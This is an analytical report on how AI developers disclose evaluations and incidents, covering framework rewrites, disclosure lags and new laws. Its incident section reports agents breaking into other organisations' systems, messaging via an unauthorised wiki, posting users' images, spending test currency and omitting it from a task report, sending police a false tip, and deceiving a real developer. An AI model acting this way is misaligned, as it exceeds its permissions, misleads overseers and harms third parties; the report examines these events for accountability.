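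Embedded evaluators could improve safety even if the public never reads their findings, because they could persuade a company to fix a problem before releasing a model. They would improve disclosure only if they could publish what they found, including important results the company had left out. A useful test would be whether an embedded evaluator can publish a disagreement over a risk rating without the company's approval.

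### When a summary would be enough

Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold details besides the risk of helping someone make a weapon. A full description of how a company protects its model weights could help someone steal them, and competitors could learn from a detailed account of how it trains its models or gets the best performance from them.

A company can often avoid creating a security risk by publishing a summary that says which protections exist without explaining how to defeat them. Wang and colleagues found that at least one company met each of the three indicators for protecting model weights. Anthropic disclosed that it had a programme for detecting insider threats, and OpenAI and Microsoft described controls on access to their models.

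Where details could help someone cause harm, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer leave them out, give them to an independent body such as an AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body. A developer could also publish one example question with the dangerous parts removed. Publishing the whole test could also put its questions into the training data of later models, a risk that is much smaller with one example.

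Reed and colleagues added the human scores missing from Google's report using existing research, so neither danger nor secrecy seems a good explanation for the omission. Publishing a margin of error also wouldn't help an attacker make a weapon or a competitor train a model. A developer that leaves out such information needs some other reason, though it may simply not have thought to include it.

Trade secrets are harder to judge. A company could disclose the percentage overlap between its training data and a test without releasing the data. It could also say whether the model had its safeguards on, whether it could use other software, and how many attempts it had at each question. These facts would probably give competitors little help, and readers would understand the score much better.

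A summary is not enough when a safety claim depends on details the developer withholds. If a company says a model is safe because expert testers tried hard and failed to get dangerous help from it, readers need to know how hard they tried. When the testing methods are secret, an independent reviewer has to examine them and say publicly whether they support the claim.

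## How soon AI developers disclosed incidents involving their own models

In 2026, several developers discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests or training. Most of their announcements can be dated to the day. Readers expect an evaluation report, which usually accompanies a product launch, but they don't expect an announcement of a break-in because often only the developer knows it happened.

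We measure two lags for each incident, both ending with the first public account that identifies the developer. The lag from the event itself shows how long the public knew nothing. The lag from when the developer learned of the incident better indicates the company's willingness to disclose it.

### Hugging Face spoke before OpenAI

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and attributed it to an autonomous AI system. The company had also gone to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, but did not know whose AI system it was.

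The agents were OpenAI's. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security alert on 19 July led its staff to the agents, and the next day they linked them to the intrusion and told Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July, ten days after the attack began and one day after its staff made the link.

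OpenAI had known about some unauthorized activity by agents for about eight weeks when it disclosed the incident on 21 July. In late May, an internal team noticed that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led responders to similar activity, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July and resumed testing two days later. The attack had not yet happened when these signs appeared, but OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July incident did not know how significant the agents' messages were.

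OpenAI was under pressure to release more details by 24 July, when it promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). It published its full 37-page report on 26 August, 36 days after its first announcement. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore did not cover the missed warnings of May and June.

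OpenAI's report also described unauthorised use of Hugging Face accounts on 26 May, three months before publication. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack.

### One testing company and four developers

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, Anthropic had found that its models had broken into three organisations, in incidents going back to April. On 27 July it notified two of them, neither of which had noticed anything, but it could not at first reach the third. It published its findings on 30 July.

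All three incidents happened in tests involving Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity evaluations for AI developers. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

Other developers had also used Irregular. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular confirmed that breaches by models from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google were part of the same issue, and that it had told the developers concerned in late July. The four companies therefore learned of closely related problems within about a week of each other, so their announcements are unusually easy to compare.

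Meta disclosed its incident on 5 August. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July, and OpenAI's incident was public by the end of August. Google confirmed on 18 September that its model had hacked three companies in May. The confirmation came after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, according to the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

Irregular learned of the problem from Anthropic on 27 July. If Irregular told Google by the end of that month, Google said nothing publicly for 49 to 53 days. Anthropic published within a week of starting its search, even though investigating a breach takes time and it also had three affected organisations to deal with.

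### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and the government says the agent accessed no personal information.

OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made it public on 24 September after a phone call with Sam Altman, and complained that OpenAI had taken too long. The government shares responsibility for the last two weeks of the delay, since it also knew about the intrusion by then and could have disclosed it sooner.

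### What later searches found

On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six further incidents and a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). On 25 September, it said that it had notified dozens of outside organisations about its agents' behaviour, and that agents had posted more than 50 images from ChatGPT users online. It would not say when they had posted the images, according to Știrile ProTV's *53 de imagini ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT, divulgate de agenții OpenAI*, which relays reporting by the Guardian. By 26 September, the number of organisations notified had passed 100, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

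On 15 October OpenAI published details of four incidents from June, one of which has a complete set of dates. The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) reports that on 26 June a research model spent someone else's test currency, which has no real value, without permission. The model did not mention this when it reported finishing its task. OpenAI discovered the spending on 25 September.

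Anthropic made two more disclosures that month. On 9 October it said that on 18 July a model had sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police website had marked the tip as spam. On 23 October it described a test by the UK AI Security Institute that summer, in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 kept trying to deceive a real software developer even after Anthropic told the model that it was dealing with real people.

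| Case, 2026 | Event | Developer learned | Those affected told | Public | Days from event | Days from learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 21 July | 10 | 1–2 |
| Anthropic, three breaches | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July | 30 July | 91–120 | 6–7 |
| Meta | May | Late July | Unknown | 5 August | 66–96 | 5–9 |
| OpenAI, Irregular's tests | May | 29 July | Unknown | By end of August | 122 at most | 33 at most |
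| Google | May | Late July | Unknown | 18 September | 110–140 | 49–53 |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | 24 September | 98 | 24–54 |
| OpenAI, test currency | 26 June | 25 September | Unknown | 15 October | 111 | 20 |
| Anthropic, police tip | 18 July | Unknown | Unknown | 9 October | 83 | Unknown |
| Anthropic, UK institute's test | Summer | Unknown | Unknown | 23 October | At least a month | Unknown |

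Where only the month is known, the range covers every day in that month. The May dates for Meta and for OpenAI's tests with Irregular come from Constantin. Constantin places all four companies' incidents in May, although Anthropic dates its earliest to April.

Much of the delay in informing the public came before the developers knew about the incidents. In the test-currency case, OpenAI took 91 days to notice and 20 to publish. Anthropic's earliest breach went unnoticed for at least 84 days. Publishing faster would have made little difference in these cases, but checking the records during the tests could have shortened the delay by months. In Google's case, however, at least a third of the delay came after the company had been told.

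### Who spoke first

Developers gave the first public account of Anthropic's incidents, Meta's, and the one involving test currency. In the three of these cases with known discovery dates, they published 5 to 20 days after discovery. Outsiders prompted disclosure in the other three well-dated cases: a victim in the Hugging Face attack, a government in the Medicare portal case, and journalists in Google's case. Disclosure took at least 24 days in the Medicare and Google cases, but only one or two days in the Hugging Face attack.

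OpenAI had little to gain by delaying disclosure in July. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and when the two companies shared findings on 20 July, Hugging Face reported that its investigation had found traces of OpenAI's systems. It would probably have identified OpenAI soon. A victim that knows it has been attacked can therefore greatly speed up disclosure, but many of the organisations in these cases did not know they had been attacked.

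Journalists and governments can be the first to reveal an incident only if the company has not yet disclosed it, so the cases they reveal will tend to be those in which the company waited. The longer lags in the other two cases therefore do not show that outside pressure slows companies down.

Anthropic's July announcement is the best example of a developer volunteering bad news, because the victims Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. But Anthropic also had reasons other than openness to disclose the incidents. OpenAI had just admitted to a more serious attack, and Anthropic listed several ways in which its own incidents were milder. Irregular also worked for Anthropic's competitors, so the incidents might have become public anyway.

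Transluce, an outside research lab, revealed one possible case on its own. On 28 September, it reported failed attempts to hack a Canadian government website on 28 May and 9 June. Transluce said the attempts resembled the behaviour of OpenAI's agents but that it could not confidently attribute them to OpenAI. The report came 123 days after the first attempt.

An outsider can report an incident much faster when it runs the model itself. The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* describes how the Canadian developer Cohere reported suspicious behaviour by a Chinese company's model within about three days of noticing it. Cohere had blocked the attempted upload, so it had no victim to notify. It also sells competing models, which gave it a reason to publicize the problem.

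### Reasons for waiting

Security specialists often delay an announcement for good reasons. When they find a software flaw, they usually give the software's maker time to fix it, often about 90 days, before they describe it publicly. After a breach, the victim may need to shut out the intruder first, the police may ask for silence, and early accounts are often wrong.

An unfinished software fix or a victim who has not yet been reached is a better reason to withhold details than to keep quiet about an incident. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack while a software supplier was still working on a fix, and left out details that could have helped an attacker. Anthropic published before it had reached all three victims, and did not name them.

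OpenAI also withholds the names of many organisations it has notified. Reporter.gr's *OpenAI*, citing the BBC, says that many had asked it to. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About 'Misaligned' AI Model Activity* says the organisations remain free to identify themselves. Withholding the names protects them from embarrassment and perhaps from further attacks, but it prevents outsiders from checking how quickly OpenAI told them.

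The amount of data is a reasonable explanation for slow discovery. CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that OpenAI is searching roughly 50 petabytes of records and expects the work to take months. Anthropic found its first three incidents in two days, but it looked only at cybersecurity tests. Neither the amount of data nor the scope of the search explains the time between discovering an incident and announcing it.

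eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that OpenAI gave another explanation after its agents used a German wiki as an unauthorised message board. The company argued that the industry has no clear standard for reporting unexpected model behaviour, especially when it falls short of a conventional security breach. That argument is fair for messages on a wiki or a few units of worthless currency, but much weaker for the Medicare intrusion, because organisations have long experience of reporting unauthorised access to their systems.

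### Whether any promise applied

None of the three main sets of voluntary commitments required a developer to tell the public about these incidents by any date. Under the White House commitments, companies promised reports on significant public releases, but the main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Under the Seoul commitments, companies promised transparency about how they manage risks, but the text does not mention reporting incidents. The Hiroshima code comes closest because it includes working towards reporting incidents and sharing information about them, but it sets no deadline, and a company could follow it by telling a government in private.

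Google's silence and OpenAI's delay over Medicare therefore broke none of these promises. Legal duties to report incidents are a separate matter.

Companies made new promises after their incidents became public. OpenAI kept its promise of a technical report, and it promised a framework "in the coming weeks" for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. Anthropic promised to release a redacted transcript of one incident within a week. It also said on 30 July that it was discussing an independent review with METR, and a month later it was still planning one.

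### Incidents that are still secret

These cases cannot show how often developers disclose incidents, because nobody outside the companies knows how many there were. A list of known incidents leaves out those a developer never noticed and those it noticed but kept to itself.

The second group appears to be large. By late September, the Guardian had counted just over 15 OpenAI incidents made public by the company, researchers or Albanese. A person familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI had identified about two dozen by mid-September. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the safety of its tests. Inc. Russia reports that the case cites at least 80 incidents, most of which had not been public. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety and says the suit singles it out for risks that all large developers face.

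The gap between these figures does not prove concealment, since OpenAI was still working through its records and may have counted incidents differently. But the table probably understates the lags, because it omits incidents that developers have found but not yet published.

The list also favours developers that do not look for incidents. OpenAI has the most entries partly because it has searched so much of its data and published some of what it found. A company that never checked its records would have no entries, just like one whose models had behaved perfectly.

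## What happens when a promise is rewritten or becomes law

Companies can rewrite their voluntary promises, and legislatures can replace them with legal duties. Both happened in early 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its safety framework and California's law on disclosure by frontier AI developers came into force.

A company breaks a promise when it fails to do what the version in force requires. If it announces a weaker version and then follows it, it has changed the promise rather than broken it. The distinction matters when judging the company's honesty, but readers can lose a document in either case.

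### What Anthropic promised before and after

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic wrote either a capability report arguing that a model was far enough from a dangerous level of capability or, if it could not show this, a safeguards report describing its protections. It published summaries of both.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, introduced two documents. A Risk Report assesses the overall danger from all of the company's public models. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for better protections, and Anthropic promises to report whether it meets them.

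| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A new public model | Summaries of its capability and safeguards reports; a model card if the model is significant | A discussion of its risks, if it is significantly more capable than those in the last Risk Report |
| Regular publication | Updates on plans, expected at least every 6–12 months | A Risk Report every 3–6 months |
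| A model used only inside the company | Evaluation details, probably for the US government only | A published discussion within 30 days of deciding that it adds significant risk |
| Breaches of the policy | "Periodically release information" on internal reports of possible breaches | "May provide public notice" of confirmed breaches that involve a material safety risk |
| Outside review | Yearly check on whether Anthropic followed its procedures | The same check, plus review of some Risk Reports |
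| Changes to the policy | Published before they take effect | Published on or before the day they take effect |

The new version is stronger on regular reporting and on models that Anthropic uses internally, which previously had no deadline for public disclosure. It is weaker on the company's own breaches, because Anthropic used to promise some information about suspected ones and can now keep even a confirmed, serious breach from the public.

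The text also no longer includes the promise of a model card for each significant new model. Anthropic still publishes system cards, but anyone who wanted to hold it to that practice would now have to rely on another commitment or on the law.

Anthropic announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect. The old wording required it to publish the new text before the change took effect, so it complied only if it published the text some hours earlier. The new wording allows publication on the same day. Anthropic also lists no marked-up comparison for version 3.0, although it lists one for version 2.2 and for each of the three revisions after 3.0. A comparison may not help much with a complete rewrite, but without one readers have to find the dropped promises themselves.

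### The reasons for the rewrite

The most controversial change was to a promise about safety rather than publication. Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, although a footnote in version 2.2 allowed it to lower those safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

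When it announced version 3.0, the company said that capability levels had proved more ambiguous than it expected, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet the strictest security standards alone. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

These arguments may justify a weaker promise to pause, but they don't explain why Anthropic should publish less about its own breaches, which it can disclose without help from competitors or governments. The announcement gives no reason for publishing less.

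Anthropic's critics and defenders disagreed mainly about the promise to pause. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow in practice.

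Both can be right. Anthropic had always reserved the power to change the policy and it announced the change, so weakening the text did not in itself breach the rules on amendment. But a promise that a company can withdraw just when it becomes hard to keep does little to protect anyone who relied on it.

An earlier revision shows how a small breach can lead to a looser rule. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. Its new policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said the shorter interval had forced its staff to test more often at the expense of quality. That explanation is plausible, and Anthropic admitted the breach without outside pressure. Still, anyone who counted only breaches of the version in force would record an improvement, even though the rule had been loosened.

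### Whether the new documents appeared

Anthropic published its first Risk Report on the day version 3.0 took effect. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the second followed on 14 August, which was 171 days later and ten days before the six-month limit. Anthropic also published the Roadmap in February, and on 2 April it reported that it had met two of the Roadmap's goals and replaced one of them with more detailed goals.

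The August report contained unwelcome news. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the contractor chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic also raised its estimate from very low to low for the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and revealed that it had an internal model more capable than its best public one.

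Mowshowitz had been sceptical of Risk Reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) he admitted he had been wrong. He credited Anthropic with revealing a lot that it "did not have to disclose". That is a little generous, because the policy requires Anthropic to report noteworthy departures from the protections described in its previous report. The missing filters probably fall under that rule.

The public learned about the gap in the filters from the August report, which came out between 106 and 135 days after the gap ended. The first Risk Report had appeared in February, while the gap was still open, but Anthropic may not have known about it then. A report every six months is a slow way to disclose a problem of this kind, even when the company publishes it on time.

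The 30-day rule on internal models is harder to check. The 30 days start when Anthropic decides that a model could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. The company does not have to announce when it makes that decision, so outsiders cannot tell from the August report whether it disclosed its new internal model on time.

### Smaller changes after the rewrite

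Anthropic amended the policy four more times by July 2026. The 8 July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4, allows a Risk Report to describe the company's position as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic wanted to avoid having to add recent developments to a long report at short notice. It used the full 30 days in August, when its report covered the period to 15 July.

A model released during those 30 days can therefore be missing from a new Risk Report. If it is significantly more capable than earlier models, Anthropic must still publish a separate analysis of it.

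Version 3.4 improved the rules on redactions. Anthropic must now disclose every redaction in the public report, so readers can count them, and try to give a brief reason for each. The company says its earlier report already met this standard, and the contents page of the February report does list a redacted appendix.

However, fewer employees can now read the complete text. Version 3.0 promised access to all staff with regular clearance, while version 3.4 promises it to at least 200 people. Anthropic argues that some information is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company. But it had relied on employees to object if the public version left out too much, and most of them can no longer compare that version with the complete text.

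By July, the policy also no longer required Anthropic to disclose an internal model solely because it posed a greater risk of chemical or biological weapons. The requirement now covers only misaligned behaviour and automated AI research. A fair reason for the narrower scope is that outsiders can't misuse a model they can't access, although they could gain access by stealing it.

Outside review is still mostly optional. It is compulsory if a model could dramatically speed up AI research and the public report omits information that readers need to judge the risk. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that the company consults on policy changes, has also been able to demand a review. According to Mowshowitz, the Trust had not done so for the August report.

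Anthropic did invite one review that its policy did not require. METR (2026) published its assessment of the February report's section on automated research on 8 May, 73 days after the report. METR also issued an updated version that reflected changes it expected Anthropic to make, with an appendix comparing the two reviews. METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section* (2026) notes that the section relies substantially on evidence the public cannot see. Readers may therefore be unable to check a report even when it has few redactions.

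Anthropic's regular disclosure improved after February, but it had already been improving before then. In May 2025 the company published a long safeguards report, which it now calls a forerunner of Risk Reports. Two weeks before the rewrite, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. The new policy may have put an existing practice on a schedule. New laws and the incidents of July 2026 also gave the company reasons to disclose more, so two punctual reports are not enough to measure the policy's effect.

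### OpenAI's revision and a disputed sentence

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The new version made its promise on evaluation reports more specific by listing what they would contain. But OpenAI limited the promise to major deployments, and that same week it released GPT-4.1 without a report.

The revision also removed persuasion from the risks that OpenAI tracks under the framework. The company said it would deal with persuasion through other rules, such as limits on political campaigning. An evaluation report can now satisfy the framework without any results on whether a model can manipulate people. OpenAI announced the change, so it was not a breach, but the public can no longer hold the company to publishing those results.

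Another new clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. OpenAI promised to acknowledge any such change publicly, which is useful because the public would otherwise have no way of knowing about it.

The day after the revision, OpenAI released o3 together with its report on the model. In February, it had published its report on deep research about three weeks after the release. OpenAI could hardly have written the o3 report in a day, so the new wording probably did not cause the improvement.

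A dispute in February 2026 fell somewhere between changing a promise and breaking it. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards against deception and sabotage when a model poses a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company treated as high-risk, without these safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, and that the safeguards were required only if a model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its meaning in the safety report released with the model.

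Outsiders can't tell from the published text whether OpenAI's reading is what it always meant or one it adopted when the model was ready. If it always meant this, it kept a badly drafted promise. Otherwise, it rewrote the promise without revising the framework. Anthropic's version 2.2 likewise let its chief executive or the officer in charge of the policy resolve unintended ambiguities, but required them to clarify the wording in the next update.

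### What the laws require

The dispute had legal as well as reputational stakes for OpenAI, because California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Europe has similar rules, and New York's take effect in January 2027. All of them distinguish between what a company must publish and what it must tell an authority.

| Law | What the public can read | What only an authority receives | Maximum penalty |
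|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework; a report on each new frontier model, by the day of release | Incident reports, normally within 15 days; summaries of risk assessments for internal use | $1 million per violation |
| European Union, AI Act and code of practice | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks | Full frameworks, model reports and reports of serious incidents | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
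| New York, RAISE Act | Safety framework | Incident reports, within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California's attorney general enforces the state's law. New York's attorney general can bring cases, and the state is also creating an oversight office in its financial regulator. The European Commission's AI Office checks compliance in Europe. Illinois goes further with SB 315, under which audits begin in 2028.

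California's rule on model reports sets a deadline, which the voluntary commitments do not. It also defines frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them, so a company cannot avoid a report by calling its model experimental or second-best. But developers rarely publish that amount, so outsiders may be unable to prove that the rule covers a particular model.

The law also requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Developers can still weaken their frameworks, as long as they explain why.

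Late amendments made SB 53 weaker than its supporters had planned. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith. They also removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure rules. The state now receives summaries of those assessments in confidence.

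The penalty is small for the developers with the strictest duties. They have annual revenue of at least $500 million, so the maximum for one violation is at most 0.2% of that revenue. For a company with annual revenue of €20 billion, the European maximum would be €600 million, or 3%.

Making a framework binding can also encourage companies to promise less in it. Anthropic addresses California's requirements in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. This is a sensible way to keep a broad policy from becoming a list of legal obligations, but it also means the company could breach the more ambitious Responsible Scaling Policy without breaking the law.

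A new law could end an older promise. Companies accepted the White House commitments only until similar regulation came into force, so a company might now argue that SB 53 has replaced its promise to publish evaluation reports. The law concentrates on catastrophic risks, while the White House promise also covered bias and other harms to society, so readers could lose information about those harms if the argument succeeded. Anthropic does not appear to have taken this position, since in July 2026 it updated a public account of how it was meeting its voluntary commitments.

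### California's first year

Companies have published documents in response to SB 53, but the record is too short to show that the law made them more punctual. OpenAI released a safety report with GPT-5.3-Codex in February, as the law required, but it had done the same for o3 and GPT-5 in 2025, when no such law applied. A stronger test would be whether companies that published late or not at all in 2025, such as xAI, now publish on the day of release.

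No decision on the Midas Project's complaint is publicly known. The attorney general has since sued OpenAI over the safety of its tests, and the case might show how strictly California reads companies' safety promises.

The law did less for the public after the Hugging Face attack. KQED reported that it did not cover the incident. SB 53 covers several types of critical incident, but late amendments limited some of them to events that cause actual harm, generally death or injury. A developer may therefore have no duty to report that its model broke into another company's computers, even if it has lost control of the model.

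Reporting an incident to the state would not have told the public much anyway. The state's emergency services office publishes only a yearly summary that combines incidents and leaves out companies' names, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). Outsiders will see roughly how many incidents developers reported, but not which developer reported late. The law protects employees responsible for assessing risks if they report serious dangers or violations, which may bring some hidden cases to the state's attention.

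In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had lobbied against the year before. One expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might help prevent a catastrophe but could also hinder competitors. OpenAI made the request a month after admitting its part in the Hugging Face attack, when it had good reason to show regulators and investors that it took safety seriously. A company's support for a stricter law is weak evidence of its openness unless it starts meeting the stricter standard before it has to.

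### Europe's private reports

The European rules have so far produced more information for officials than for the public. Providers of the most advanced models have had legal duties since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. The Commission says its AI Office received information from providers during that year and held technical discussions with them about reducing risks. Most of the relevant providers had signed the code of practice.

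These discussions may have made models safer, but outsiders cannot check because the full reports stay with the AI Office. The AI Act does require providers to publish a summary of their training data. The code calls for only summaries of evaluation results, and only where they are needed.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). No formal information request or fine under these powers is publicly known. But the AI Office can ask a company for information without announcing it, so it is hard to tell from public records how active the office has been.

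The office may also be short of staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the organisation Pour Demain judged the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising these models by 2030. The American law on drug trials had much larger potential fines than SB 53, but years of weak enforcement left many results unpublished. Enforcement in Europe could also be weak.

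### The White House accord

In June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered officials to write a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced AI models. They finished it by the 1 August deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August, but that the White House would not release it to the public. Semafor noted that companies outside the meeting might have to decide whether to take part in a scheme they had not read about.

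On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an accord to "self-police" AI development. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but the accord has no legal force.

None of the reported terms requires a company to publish anything. An auditor could still find problems that the company then fixes, and could tell its directors what staff had kept from them. But unless the auditor's findings become public, readers will not know whether the company has kept its promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI promised more openness at the White House in 2023.
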